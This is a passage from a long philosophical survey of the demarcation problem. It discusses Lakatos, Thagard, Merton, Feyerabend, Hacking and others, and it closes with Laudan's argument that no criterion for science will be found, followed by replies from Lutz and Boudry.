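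The programme's most famous novel fact was the return of a comet. Using Newton's theory, Edmond Halley concluded that the comet of 1682 was the one seen in 1531 and 1607, and he predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. Halley gave only this rough date, although Lakatos told his radio audience that he had calculated the return to the minute. Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues later spent months working out how Jupiter and Saturn would delay the comet, and their date for its closest approach to the sun was still wrong by about a month. But the comet did return, and no rival theory had given anyone a reason to expect it. Meanwhile, Newtonians had kept to the programme even though they knew that the *Principia* did not correctly explain the moon's motion.

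Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrial country. When living standards rose and the revolution came in Russia, they explained both only afterwards, and in his view they never predicted a surprising fact that turned out to be true. Popper had made a similar complaint, but Lakatos objected that Marxists had produced nothing new by protecting their core beliefs. He did not object to the protection itself, since Newtonians had done the same.

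### When a programme is dead

In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that all atoms are made of hydrogen atoms, which implies that every atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. But chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5, and repeated purification did not change that. Lakatos dated the struggle over Prout's idea from 1815 to 1911, and Prout's followers more or less won it. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights of about 35 and 37, that chemical purification could not separate. A chemist who abandoned Prout's idea in 1860 would have had good reason to, but would have missed this explanation.

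Cases like Prout's led Lakatos to say that there is no instant rationality in science. He thought scientists should shelter a young programme from a powerful rival for a while, and should drop an old one only when a rival explains its successes and predicts more. He added that scientists can honestly stick with a degenerating programme as long as its record stays public. Even a famous experiment may look decisive only much later. In 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, but for years most physicists tried to explain the result within ether theory. By Lakatos's count, it took about twenty-five years for the experiment to become the great refutation described in textbooks.

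Lakatos knew that readers might suspect him of allowing anything. He answered that experiments routinely decide between successive versions of one programme, and that a programme that repeatedly tries and fails to recover has lost. But he never said how long a programme should have to recover, and the example of Prout suggests that any fixed number of years would be wrong. His standard therefore works well for judging programmes that are over, but it is much less helpful to someone who has to decide today whether a struggling field is science. Lakatos mentioned the option of calling a young programme "prescientific" until its first real success, but then a scientist could spend her whole career without knowing whether she was doing science.

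A field can also stagnate even when its members do everything one could ask of them. Researchers might publish their failures, compare their theory fairly with its rivals and revise it every year, yet predict nothing new in forty years. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Lakatos would have to call their field pseudoscientific. That seems unfair, since they may just have chosen a hard subject.

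In 1978 the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that a theory is pseudoscientific if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it has long progressed less than alternative theories and faces many unsolved problems. Second, its followers make little effort to solve those problems, don't care how the theory compares with others, and pick and choose among the evidence for and against it. A theory that has fallen behind but whose researchers work hard on its problems meets only the first condition, so it isn't pseudoscientific. Astrology meets both, although Thagard thought it had become a pseudoscience only when nineteenth-century psychology offered another account of personality.

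One of the two objections Monton (2013) raises in *Pseudoscience* concerns biorhythms, a fad that derived a person's good and bad days from their date of birth. Thagard accepted that he couldn't call biorhythms a pseudoscience, because nobody had an alternative theory of such cycles. Monton thinks the evidence against biorhythms, and the way believers ignored it, should be enough to call them one. He is surely right, because the lack of a rival theory doesn't make a doctrine respectable.

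Monton also objects with a thought experiment. In a stagnant field, nine-tenths of the people work hard on its problems and the rest don't. An evil scientist then kills all the hard workers at a conference. By Thagard's definition, the murders turn the field's theory into a pseudoscience, which Monton finds implausible. This is less implausible if the label describes a practice, since the practice has changed for the worse. But Thagard applied the label to the theory, which the murders did not change.

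Ten years later Thagard had replaced this definition with a list of features. *Paul Thagard's Demarcation Criteria* describes the later proposals as statements of what is "usually the case" with a pseudoscience, for instance that its theory is neither simple nor unified. The weaker form may have appealed to him because a single counterexample, such as biorhythms, refutes an "if and only if" claim but not a claim about what is usual.

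### Fitting in with other sciences

In 1998 George Reisch proposed judging a field by its connections to other sciences rather than by its record. The established sciences form a network, in which fields share theories, methods and similar models, and he held that a field is pseudoscientific if nobody can incorporate it into that network. Creationism fails this test because its basic principles contradict those that connect the established sciences. A stagnant field can pass if it fits into the network. The test also handles many hard cases well, since mathematics supplies tools to nearly every other field and a historian who uses radiocarbon dates relies on physics.

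One objection to Reisch's criterion is that it would have excluded new sciences that were right. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the rate at which the Earth loses heat to calculate that it was probably about a hundred million years old. Charles Darwin thought natural selection needed far longer. His theory contradicted a result from physics, the most respected part of the network, but that result was wrong. Physicists have since used radioactivity to date the Earth at about four and a half billion years.

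Reisch can reply that a field only has to fit adequately. Darwin's theory clashed with physics on one point but connected with geology, embryology and animal breeding on many others, whereas young-earth creationism conflicts with neighbouring fields almost everywhere. This reply is fair for Darwin, but it would not help a new science that began with few connections. Such sciences must have existed, since the first sciences had no network to join. Fitting in also cannot be enough to make a field a science, because car repair agrees with physics and chemistry too.

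### Merton's norms and openness

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described the scientific community by four norms it expects its members to follow. Universalism means that scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. What he called communism means that findings belong to the whole community rather than to the people who made them. Disinterestedness means that scientific institutions restrain the effects of personal and ideological motives, and organized scepticism means that scientists may scrutinise beliefs cherished in other institutions, such as churches.

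Merton offered these norms as facts about an institution. A vain and greedy chemist is therefore not a counterexample to disinterestedness, provided that referees and rivals keep her motives from affecting what enters the textbooks. *To be Scientific is to be Communist* (Bright and Heesen 2023) cites a 2010 survey in which more than 75% of scientists endorsed each norm and at most about 25% endorsed any of the opposing principles. In other surveys, support for the norm of sharing reached 95%. These surveys measure what scientists approve of, which may differ from what they do under close competition.

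Bright and Heesen use the norm of communism alone as their criterion. They call a claim scientific if researchers make it "appropriately available to the scientific community" and nobody's property rights keep others from using or evaluating it. On this view, a claim can be more or less scientific. The criterion excludes alchemists who kept secret journals, and also cranks, who share their work eagerly but don't accept that anyone else has a right to judge it. It includes history and mathematics as easily as physics, which suits the broad sense of "science".

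Bright and Heesen deliberately leave truth and good method out of their criterion. They argue that much real science is mistaken or mediocre, and that a study is still science even if the researchers don't find the effect they were looking for. They openly aim to criticise commercial research. Companies have hidden or spun results about smoking, sugar and fossil fuels, and Bright and Heesen want a definition that denies such work the prestige of science. They don't claim to have settled the demarcation problem.

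Suppose a drug company runs a flawless trial. The chemists randomise the patients properly, nobody knows who is getting the drug until the end, and the statistics are correct. The trial shows that the drug doesn't work, and the company withholds the report. By Bright and Heesen's criterion this trial is not scientific, although an identical trial published by a university would be. If the company releases the same report ten years later, the trial becomes scientific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that flawless commercial research fails Bright and Heesen's test, and that they seem to intend this.

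The verdict is easier to accept when the company has run many trials. Suppose the drug is useless, and each trial has a one in twenty chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one of twenty trials does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company publishes the successes and keeps the other trials secret, doctors may well read a favourable report of a worthless drug, even though the chemists made no mistake in any trial.

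This is a strong argument for openness, but it shows that openness matters because it helps the community avoid error. A single unpublished trial can still give the company's managers excellent reasons to drop the drug. Calling that trial pseudoscience, as Bright and Heesen are willing to do, stretches the word, because the company hasn't made any claims about the hidden report. It would be more accurate to say that the chemists did good research and their employer kept it out of science.

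Openness can't be sufficient either, unless one already knows which community counts as scientific. Astrologers publish too, and Kuhn mentions bitter quarrels between their schools. Bright and Heesen admit that they start with some institutions that are plainly scientific and then include whoever takes part in the same activity. Their criterion can therefore settle who has joined the scientific community, but it presupposes an answer to what made that community scientific.

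### Researchers who work alone

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper imagined that Robinson Crusoe had built laboratories and observatories on his island and written many papers whose results matched those of real scientists. Popper denied that this was fully science, because Crusoe had nobody else to check his results and correct his prejudices.

Kuhn would probably have been less strict about a scientist working alone. He held that people learn from their mistakes because a group with established rules can identify them. But a trained chemist who is shipwrecked still knows those rules and can go on solving puzzles for years. Merton's norms don't apply to her, since they describe an institution. Bright and Heesen would count her results as scientific once other chemists could examine them.

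Lakatos's definition of science does not, in principle, require a community. He said that a theory's scientific value is independent of the minds that create or understand it, so a hermit could develop a progressive programme. In practice, even Newton relied on other people. He used the observations of John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, for his theory of the moon, and he told Flamsteed how to correct them, which Flamsteed came to resent.

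Henry Cavendish, a rich and extremely shy Englishman, provides a real case similar to Crusoe's. In the early 1770s he placed one metal globe inside another and showed that the force between electric charges falls off with the square of the distance, with an error in the exponent of at most one part in a hundred. He didn't publish the result. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb announced the law in 1785, and Cavendish's account appeared only in 1879, in James Clerk Maxwell's edition of his papers. For a century the experiment contributed nothing to the science of electricity, which is consistent with the community definitions. But hardly anyone would deny that Cavendish was doing research while he worked alone, and if he was, the reason must lie in how he did the work.

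## Whether all research shares one method

Cavendish may have been doing research just because he followed the right method, which a person can do alone. Many nineteenth-century writers thought that a shared method also united the sciences. Karl Pearson, a British mathematician who helped to found modern statistics, gave an especially bold version of this view in 1892. He held that the sciences share no subject matter. In his view, anyone who classifies facts, sees how they are related and describes the order in which they follow each other is a man of science, whether the facts concern distant stars, the digestive organs of a worm or the history of mankind. Pearson accepted even folklore as science if people studied it in this way, and he thought he had learned some of his own sense of method from a teacher of Greek grammar.

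If Pearson was right, the broad sense of "science" has a simple basis, because historians and physicists apply the same method to different facts. But those who believed in a single method disagreed about what it was.

### Mill and Whewell

The best-known disagreement was between William Whewell and the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought that scientists have to add an idea that the facts don't contain. Kepler had a long list of observed positions of Mars, but he had to think of the ellipse himself, after trying other curves that didn't fit. Whewell called this step the colligation of facts. A scientist then tests the idea, and Whewell was most impressed when a hypothesis devised for one class of facts also explained another, as Newton's law of gravity explained the tides as well as the motions of the planets.

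Mill replied that Kepler had only described what was already there. A navigator who sails around a piece of land and calls it an island is likewise summing up what he has seen. Mill reserved the word "induction" for inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones, and he set out five methods for finding causes. The method of difference compares two situations that are alike except in one circumstance. If the effect occurs only where that circumstance is present, it is at least part of the cause. A mechanic uses this method when he swaps one part, leaves everything else alone and finds that the engine no longer stalls.

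Whewell and Mill also disagreed about what a successful prediction proves. Whewell thought that a hypothesis that correctly predicts facts of a new kind must be true. Mill objected that some other hypothesis might predict the same facts. Physicists had predicted the behaviour of light very well by treating it as waves in an ether, but Mill still refused to treat the ether as proved. He was right about the ether, though his own five methods would not have led anyone to the wave theory. Skorupski (2005), in *Inductive science*, considers it an important question whether anyone can justify reasoning from hypotheses without Whewell's idealism, his view that the mind supplies the fundamental ideas of each science.

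The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Method* concludes that Whewell's and Mill's methods look similar, and that the two men differed mainly over whether laws of nature are necessary truths. This understates their disagreement, since they would have given a physicist of the 1840s opposite advice about the ether. Whewell's view also gives little support to the idea of a single method, because he expected different sciences to advance by different procedures, depending on whether a field lacked facts or clear ideas.

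### Reduction, method and connection

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking counted eleven separate claims that people can make when they call science unified. Pascual-Alba and Navarro (2023) sort through them in *Hacking on Unity, or How to Pluralize the History and Philosophy*. One is reduction, the claim that a single basic theory will eventually account for everything the other theories describe. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that physicists already knew the laws underlying the whole of chemistry, and in 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed that all the sciences would eventually reduce to particle physics. Pearson's claim about method is independent of reduction. A statistician could study crime in cities by Pearson's method without expecting anyone to derive crime rates from the behaviour of particles.

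A more modest claim is that the sciences are connected in practice, because researchers borrow each other's results, instruments and mathematics. In his *Adirondack Summer School Lectures* (1905), Peirce described an astronomer who consults a student of optics. The student of optics understands the principles of lenses better, but the astronomer knows better how to apply them to a telescope. Hacking's example was a microscope that metallurgists used first and cell biologists later adopted.

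Fields can be closely connected without sharing a method. In 2000 the Egyptologist Kate Spence published a new way of dating the Great Pyramid. The sides of Egyptian pyramids miss true north by small angles that differ from one pyramid to the next. Spence proposed that the builders had aligned the pyramids using a pair of stars, whose positions shift as the earth's axis slowly wobbles, so the size of each error could be used to date the pyramid. Critics soon disputed her choice of stars, but whether or not she was right, her argument connected two fields that use different methods. Astronomers use laws of motion to calculate where a star stood 4,500 years ago. Egyptologists had dated the same kings by adding up the lengths of reigns in damaged and conflicting lists, and had to judge which list to trust without such laws to guide them.

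Hacking distinguished two kinds of unity, "singleness" and "harmonious integration". Most current work on unity concerns integration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Science* describes how interdisciplinary research has replaced projects to unify all of science. But successful collaboration between fields is not evidence that they share a method. It may even be a reason to doubt that they do, since people often collaborate with others who can do things they can't.

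### Rules that successful scientists broke

*Against Method* (1975), by the Austrian-born philosopher Paul Feyerabend, is the most famous attack on the idea of a scientific method. Feyerabend had worked with Popper in London, and for years he criticised falsificationism from within Popper's school. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, he announced in letters to friends in December 1967 that he was breaking with the school. He had noticed that Popper's rule worked only within limits, and had come to think that this was true of every rule.

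Feyerabend took rules that sound like common sense and looked for episodes in which science advanced because someone broke them. One such rule is to give up a theory that conflicts with well-established observations. In the early seventeenth century, opponents of Copernicus seemed to have a decisive observation against his theory. A stone takes about three seconds to fall from a 45-metre tower. If the earth turns once a day, a tower in Italy moves about a kilometre east in that time, so the stone should land a kilometre to the west, but it lands at the foot of the tower. Anyone who followed the rule would have given up the theory that the earth moves.

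Galileo kept the claim that the earth moves and reinterpreted the observation. He argued that the stone shares the tower's motion, and that people don't notice motion they share, so someone watching the stone sees only part of its motion. He proposed this new account of motion to protect a theory that was in doubt. Feyerabend added that Galileo relied on the telescope without an adequate theory of why it could be trusted for observing the sky, and that he won people over by rhetoric as well as argument.

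Feyerabend concluded that the only rule that would never hold back progress is "anything goes". Many readers took this as advice, or as permission to believe whatever they liked. He later called it the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who looks closely at history, meaning that someone who insists on a universal rule will find no other without exceptions. In his *Introduction to the Fourth Edition* of Feyerabend's book, Hacking insists that Feyerabend was defending the many methods of the various sciences and did not want to replace them with New Age beliefs.

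Feyerabend's argument works against rules without exceptions, but much less well against rules of thumb, because a rule can be good advice even if Galileo did well to ignore it. Feyerabend also chose his cases from scientists who turned out to be right. A fair test would include everyone who held on to a theory despite plain evidence against it, and most of those people are forgotten because they were wrong. And we call Galileo's move progress partly because later evidence supported him. In 1851, for example, Léon Foucault hung a pendulum in Paris whose plane of swing slowly turned as the earth rotated beneath it. Galileo's case is therefore consistent with a very weak rule, that somebody has to check a claim eventually.

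Feyerabend's thesis, as he stated it, allows all research to have a rule in common, provided that other activities follow it too. In a passage that *The Anarchist and the Hockey Stick* quotes, he held that there are "no elements that occur in every scientific investigation but are missing elsewhere".

### Styles of reasoning

Science may instead have several methods, few enough to list. The historian Alistair Crombie distinguished six styles of scientific thinking in European history: deducing results from postulates, as mathematicians do; exploring nature by experiment; building hypothetical models; classifying things by comparing them; analysing populations statistically; and explaining something by tracing how it developed, as historians of language do.

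Hacking adopted Crombie's list of styles of scientific thinking and argued that each style has its own history and introduces its own objects. For example, no one could be right or wrong about a country's unemployment rate until people had begun to reason statistically about populations. Each style also has its own standards for whether someone has found something out, which Hacking called self-authentication. He denied that any set of features belongs to all sciences and only to them. Yet he thought that the styles distinguish the sciences from other practices, and that moral thought and most humanistic thought have no comparable techniques for staying stable.

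Hacking's use of the styles as a dividing line is hard to accept. The mechanic uses two of them when she explores by experiment and works with a model of the engine. The historian who compares two chronicles to date a siege doesn't clearly fit any of the six, though scholars have used stable techniques for judging documents for centuries. One can also raise Popper's objection to Kuhn against self-authentication, because a group of astrologers could supply its own standards too. Still, as a description of how differently researchers work, the list is far more informative than any single method Mill or Pearson proposed.

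The British philosopher John Dupré calls the unity of science a myth. He argues there is no single correct way to sort the world into kinds. Many biologists define a species as a group of organisms that breed with each other, but this definition doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, or for fossils. So biologists use different definitions for different purposes, and Dupré thinks several of them match real divisions in nature. He sees little reason to expect a unified science if the world has no single order.

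Dupré's argument is a good one against reduction, but it is weaker against a shared method. Two biologists could compare specimens in the same way and still draw different boundaries because they wanted to answer different questions. Dupré concluded that the sciences resemble each other as members of a family do, and Laudan used their variety to argue that nobody will find a definition. Both conclusions depend on how much the methods actually differ.

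### Five fields

The hypothetico-deductive method is the most widely taught candidate for a method that all research shares. A scientist proposes a hypothesis, deduces what she should observe if it is true, and then checks whether she observes it. The philosopher Carl Hempel illustrated it with Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna in the 1840s. Far more women were dying of childbed fever in one maternity ward than in the ward next door. Semmelweis rejected overcrowding as the cause, because the safer ward was more crowded. Some people blamed a priest who terrified patients by walking through the ward ringing a bell, so Semmelweis had the priest take another route, and nothing changed. Then he guessed that medical students were carrying matter from corpses on their hands. If so, fewer women should die if the students washed their hands in chlorinated lime. He had them do this, and the death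 rate fell from about 11% in 1846 to just over 1% in 1848.

Pure mathematicians also make conjectures and give them up. In *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos traced the history of Leonhard Euler's claim that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and mathematicians had to restrict the claim or redefine the solids. That looks like Semmelweis's procedure, but mathematicians differ in what they accept as a check. A standard formula for the number of primes below a given number gives an answer slightly too high in every case anyone has counted. An experimental scientist would have accepted that as a law long ago. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that the formula's answer is too low for infinitely many numbers, all beyond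 the range anyone has counted.

The hypothetico-deductive method describes fairly well how geologists tested the idea that an asteroid impact caused the dinosaurs' extinction, but not how the idea arose. In the late 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez, his father Luis and two chemists measured the iridium in a thin layer of Italian clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out. They wanted to know how long the clay had taken to form, not why the dinosaurs had died. Iridium reaches the earth in cosmic dust at a fairly steady rate, so they hoped the amount would show this. They found about thirty times the usual level and proposed that an asteroid had struck. Researchers couldn't repeat the extinction, but they could look for other consequences of an impact, including a very large crater of the right age, and around 1990 geologists identified one in Mexico.

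A taxonomist's classification of a new beetle can be wrong, even though she seems to be cataloguing rather than testing anything. Zoologists once recognised three families of deep-sea fish, the tapetails, the bignoses and the whalefishes. In 2009 a team used DNA and anatomy to show that these were the young, the males and the females of a single family. But whether a group of related species should rank as a genus or a family is largely a decision, and no observation could show it to be false.

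Historians who work in archives mostly ask whether to believe a document. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla examined a decree in which the emperor Constantine had supposedly given the popes power over the western empire. The decree lists "satraps" among the Roman officials, a term no Roman of Constantine's time would have used for them, so Valla concluded that someone had forged it much later. Describing his work as testing a hypothesis that made a failed prediction about vocabulary adds little, because all the skill lay in knowing fourth-century Latin. *The hypocritical hype about 'hypothesis'* argues that the idea of a hypothesis also suits most legal research badly, and describes "So what is your hypothesis?" as the question that doctoral students most dread.

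Engineers often care more about whether a design works than whether a statement is true. The Wright brothers' gliders had produced less lift than published tables predicted, so in late 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to two hundred model wings. They needed a reliable table from which to choose a wing, not a hypothesis about each shape, and the eventual check was whether the aeroplane flew. They also learned something true about wings, which may be enough to make the work research.

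The method Hempel described fits Semmelweis and the later part of the asteroid story. It fits the mathematician only if proof can replace observation, and the Wrights' table and the first iridium measurements only if the hypothesis is optional, and those two changes leave little of the original method.

### Counting in journals

A few researchers have examined how often scientists work in the way that philosophers describe. Hansson classified the 70 contributions that *Nature* published in 2000 under the heading "article", the journal's highest category, by whether they tested a hypothesis. The microbiologist Alex Berezow reports in *Falsification* (2016) that 49 of them had no hypothesis and instead answered open questions, such as what structure a protein has. Of the other 21, he reports, only two tested a hypothesis that was easier to falsify than to verify, and only one of those two hypotheses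 turned out false. *Forget About Falsification* (2006), an archaeologist's blog post on the study, adds that 17 of the articles (24%) had a hypothesis that the researchers could have tried to falsify, and that half of these would have been equally informative whichever way the test came out. Hansson concluded that one of the 70 articles followed the falsificationist recipe for successful science.

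The mathematician Ulf Persson (2016), in *Is Falsification Falsifiable?*, replied that Hansson had taken Popper too literally, and that on another reading the same articles comply fully with falsification. Persson has a point, since a published protein structure rules out every other structure, and another laboratory could show that it is wrong. But hardly any honest article could fail to comply on so broad a reading, so the compliance of all 70 articles is not evidence for it. Hansson's numbers are a serious problem for the claim that scientists set out to refute hypotheses, but not for the weaker claim that scientific results must be open to refutation.

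In *Hypothesis Testing in Scientific Practice*, Mizrahi compared fields by counting words. He searched the academic archive JSTOR in twelve subjects for terms he associated with deduction ("consequence", "implication", "entailment", "refutation") and with induction ("prediction", "forecast", "expectation", "strong support"), within ten words of "hypothesis" or "theory". Inductive terms were significantly more common in all three life sciences and in psychology, sociology and statistics, while deductive terms were in mathematics. The physical sciences showed no clear pattern, and in anthropology the result depended on whether he searched near "hypothesis" or near "theory". Mizrahi reads these differences as some evidence against a single method.

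The evidence is weak because the words don't reliably show how researchers reason. In the hypothetico-deductive method, scientists deduce predictions, yet Mizrahi counts "prediction" as inductive. In mathematics, a "hypothesis" is often the assumption of a theorem, and one of his examples, "a trivial consequence of measure theory", means that a result follows from a branch of mathematics, not that anyone has tested it. The samples were also very uneven. JSTOR held over 1.3 million publications in biology but only 781 in chemistry, of which 104 mentioned a hypothesis, so he could easily have missed a real difference among chemists. Mathematicians and biologists surely do reason differently, but their proofs and specimens are better evidence of this than the word counts.

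Another difficulty is that scientists may not describe their work as they did it. Rowbottom and Alexander (2012), in *The Role of Hypotheses in Biomechanical Research*, studied 100 recent biomechanics papers, 50 from each of two journals. Fifty-eight stated that they aimed to test a hypothesis, and none stated that it aimed to explore. In 31% of the 58, Rowbottom and Alexander at least strongly suspected that the hypothesis was included only for presentation and had not influenced the study. In one paper, two biologists set out to test whether feeding affects how butterflies fly. By their own account, they already knew that well-fed and starving butterflies fly differently, so they were measuring a known effect.

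Physics Today's *Pretending to hypothesize* (2012) reports a likely motive. A colleague told Alexander that he framed his research around hypotheses because a British funding agency preferred it. Alexander also asked eleven respected researchers in the field to classify their own three best papers. They called about five of the 33 papers (15%) fishing expeditions, meaning that they had gone looking without a hypothesis. The sample is small and the researchers chose the papers themselves, but none of the hundred papers stated such an aim.

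In 1963 the biologist Peter Medawar asked whether the scientific paper is a fraud, because it misrepresents how scientists reach their results. The usual order of introduction, methods, results and discussion often doesn't show how a discovery was made, though editors of medical journals still describe it as "a direct reflection of the process of scientific discovery". Around 2002, Dieter Braun and Albert Libchaber found that DNA in a small vessel, hot on one side and cold on the other, can gather at a thousand times its usual concentration, which may matter for the origin of life. A reader of their paper could easily think they had been looking for such an effect, but Braun told a Physics Today reporter that he had stumbled on it during a different experiment.

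A paper is good evidence of what its authors claim and which reasons their colleagues will accept, but poor evidence of what they thought of first, how many attempts they abandoned, or why they began. It may not even show that they did the work it describes. One of the *Nature* articles that Hansson cited reported superconductivity in a form of carbon at 52 degrees above absolute zero. The journal later withdrew it, after an inquiry found that the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön had fabricated or altered data in many of his papers. If researchers who publish in *Nature* also add hypotheses for show, the true share of exploratory work in Hansson's count was higher than 70%.

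### Conjecture and check

The claim that all research shares one method is easiest to defend if the method is described only in general terms. A researcher proposes an answer to a question, finds some way it could be wrong, and checks. These steps can come in any order. People who sequence a gene start without a conjecture, but the sequence they propose at the end is one, and they check it by reading the same stretch of DNA several times. The mathematician checks by looking for gaps in the proof, Valla by comparing a document's Latin with that of other documents, and the Wrights by building an aeroplane. Even Galileo, as Feyerabend describes him, fits this account if the check can come two centuries after the proposal.

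The pattern excludes a person who accepts an answer from a sacred text and stops there, and an astrologer who counts every outcome as a success. But researchers can't get much guidance from it, because the hard part is knowing what would count as a check, and fields differ on this. For example, a billion confirming cases would settle almost any question in chemistry, but they wouldn't prove a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites interview studies in which scientists could not translate general ideas about method directly into specific strategies for their own research.

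The pattern also covers much besides research. In 1910 the American philosopher John Dewey divided inquiry into five steps: feeling a difficulty, locating it, thinking of a possible solution, reasoning out what would follow, and observing or experimenting to accept or reject it. Textbooks that teach "the scientific method" as a short list of steps owe much to him. But Dewey meant the steps to describe thinking in general. He drew them partly from a student's account of trying to reach an appointment across New York by one o'clock. The student considered the elevated railway, decided on the subway, and arrived on time.

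The mechanic fits Dewey's five steps better than most of the scientists do. The car stalls, and she finds that this happens only when the engine is warm. She suspects that the ignition coil fails when it gets hot. If so, the engine should start again once she cools the coil, and it should stop stalling once she replaces it. She tries both. Her interest in one car rather than a general law doesn't set her apart from researchers. Valla was interested in one decree, the Alvarez team ended up explaining one extinction, and the historian only wants to know on what day a single siege ended.

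## Laudan's argument that no definition will be found

Larry Laudan thought that overlaps like the one between the mechanic's search and research were common. In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), he reviewed the main proposals for a criterion, from Aristotle's certainty to Popper's falsifiability, concluded that all of them had failed, and argued that philosophers should stop looking for one. Bárdos and Tuboly report in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem* (2025) that his verdict shaped the philosophy of science for decades, and that philosophers lost interest in demarcation after the paper but have since returned to it.

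### The argument in steps

Laudan didn't number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A criterion must agree with the clear cases, such as that physics is a science. It must also pick out some feature of method or evidence that gives scientific beliefs more epistemic warrant than other beliefs, and it must be precise enough to apply.
2. To do this job, it must state conditions that are both necessary and sufficient.
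3. Every criterion that anyone has proposed so far fails.
4. The activities and beliefs that we call scientific differ greatly in how well people have tested and supported them, and no feature of this kind seems to belong to all of them and to nothing else.
5. So the search for a criterion is probably futile.
6. So philosophers should drop the question and ask only which claims are well supported, whatever field they come from.

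Laudan defended the second premise by arguing that a condition that is only necessary, or only sufficient, cannot be used both to include theories in science and to exclude them. If testability is necessary but not sufficient, untestable doctrines are not science, but a testable one may or may not be. The theory that the Earth is flat, for example, is testable. If testability is sufficient but not necessary, every testable theory is science, but an untestable one cannot be excluded because it might qualify in some other way.

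Laudan defended the fourth premise by comparing cases. He wrote that what passes for science "is not all cut from the same epistemic cloth". Much speculative cosmology is not well tested, but a claim about which of two wood joints is stronger may be, since a cabinetmaker can break a hundred of each. Being well tested therefore does not distinguish science from other activities. Neither does progress, since literary critics know more about their subject than they did a century ago, while some sciences have made little progress for long periods.

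Laudan admitted he could not prove a criterion impossible, which is why the fifth step says "probably". He also didn't think all beliefs are equally good. He wanted people to keep fighting quackery, but to do it by asking whether a claim is well confirmed. He thought the words "pseudo-science" and "unscientific" added only emotion to that question.

### One condition for yes, another for no

The second premise is too strong. Lutz (2011), in *On an Allegedly Essential Feature of Criteria for the Demarcation of Science*, argues that Laudan's reasoning shows at most that a criterion must provide a necessary condition and a sufficient condition, and that these can be two different conditions. For elephants, the necessary condition could be having a trunk, and the sufficient condition could be having two elephants as parents. A zoologist could then rule out a horse and accept a newborn calf in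 an elephant herd. She couldn't decide about a mastodon, which meets only the necessary condition, but her other verdicts would still be sound.

For science, let N be the class of everything that meets the necessary condition, and S the class of everything that meets the sufficient one. Then the classes are nested:

S ⊆ science ⊆ N

Anything that meets a sufficient condition S is science, and anything that fails a necessary condition N is not. Cases that meet N but not S are undecided. Laudan demanded, in effect, a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient, which would leave no case undecided.

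Suppose that N contains every inquiry whose members accept that some result or argument could show them wrong, and that S contains every inquiry in which independent groups have repeatedly confirmed surprising predictions from a general theory. Both conditions are debatable, but they illustrate the scheme. Particle physics is in S, and an astrologer who counts every outcome as a success is outside N. The mathematician, the historian and the mechanic are in the ring, inside N but outside S. The conditions therefore settle cases that few people disputed and leave open those that make science hard to define. To narrow the ring, a philosopher would need a reason to place cases like the mechanic inside S or outside N.

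The weaker demand is also easy to meet in an empty way. "Being particle physics" is a sufficient condition for being science, but it explains nothing. Laudan's first premise rules out such answers because it requires a feature that accounts for the better support. Lutz thinks Laudan's own claims suggest that a criterion with two separate conditions is possible. Laudan accepted that most people agree about the paradigm cases, so each condition has at least some cases to capture.

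Fillion (2020), in *Discussion of "The Demise of the Demarcation Problem" (1983) by Larry Laudan*, asks whether Laudan confused a criterion with a definition. Chemists can recognise an acid because it turns litmus paper red, although that is not what makes it an acid. Perhaps science has a reliable outward sign too, even if nobody can say what science is. But acids don't try to pass the litmus test, and anyone who wants to be called a scientist, as creationists do, has a reason to copy the sign once it is known.

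### Two borders

Laudan complained that Popper's criterion is too lenient because it counts the claim that the Earth is six thousand years old as scientific. That claim is testable, though it has failed the tests. Laudan also rejected the stricter criterion that a theory must have survived serious attempts to refute it. This would admit the claim that Francis Bacon did not write Shakespeare's plays, which he considered well tested and plainly not scientific.

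In *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, Boudry (2013) replies that these complaints concern two different borders. His normative border separates claims that deserve belief from claims that are only presented as deserving it. His territorial border separates science from other respectable ways of finding things out, such as history, philosophy and everyday reasoning. The claim about the Earth's age is on the wrong side of the normative border, while the claim about Bacon is on the right side and at worst falls outside science.

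| Territory | Deserves belief | Does not deserve belief |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Nuclear physics | Cold fusion |
| History | The history of the Second World War | Holocaust denial |
| Mathematics | Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes | Methods for squaring the circle |

The normative border runs between the last two columns, and the territorial borders between the rows. The examples from physics and history are Boudry's. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, but other laboratories could not reproduce the result. Squaring the circle means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. This is impossible, but amateurs have kept sending mathematicians solutions.

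Boudry's distinction shows a problem with Laudan's first premise, which requires one criterion to mark both borders. The criterion has to match how people use the word "science", which English speakers use largely to mark a territory. It also has to pick out well-supported claims, which are found in every territory. Carpenters know many well-supported things, but nobody calls carpentry a science, so no criterion could meet both demands. Laudan's premise therefore almost guarantees his conclusion. Taking "science" in the broad sense of "Wissenschaft" helps a little, because that sense includes literary criticism and literary history, which covers questions about who wrote Shakespeare's plays. These are no longer counterexamples, but carpentry still is.

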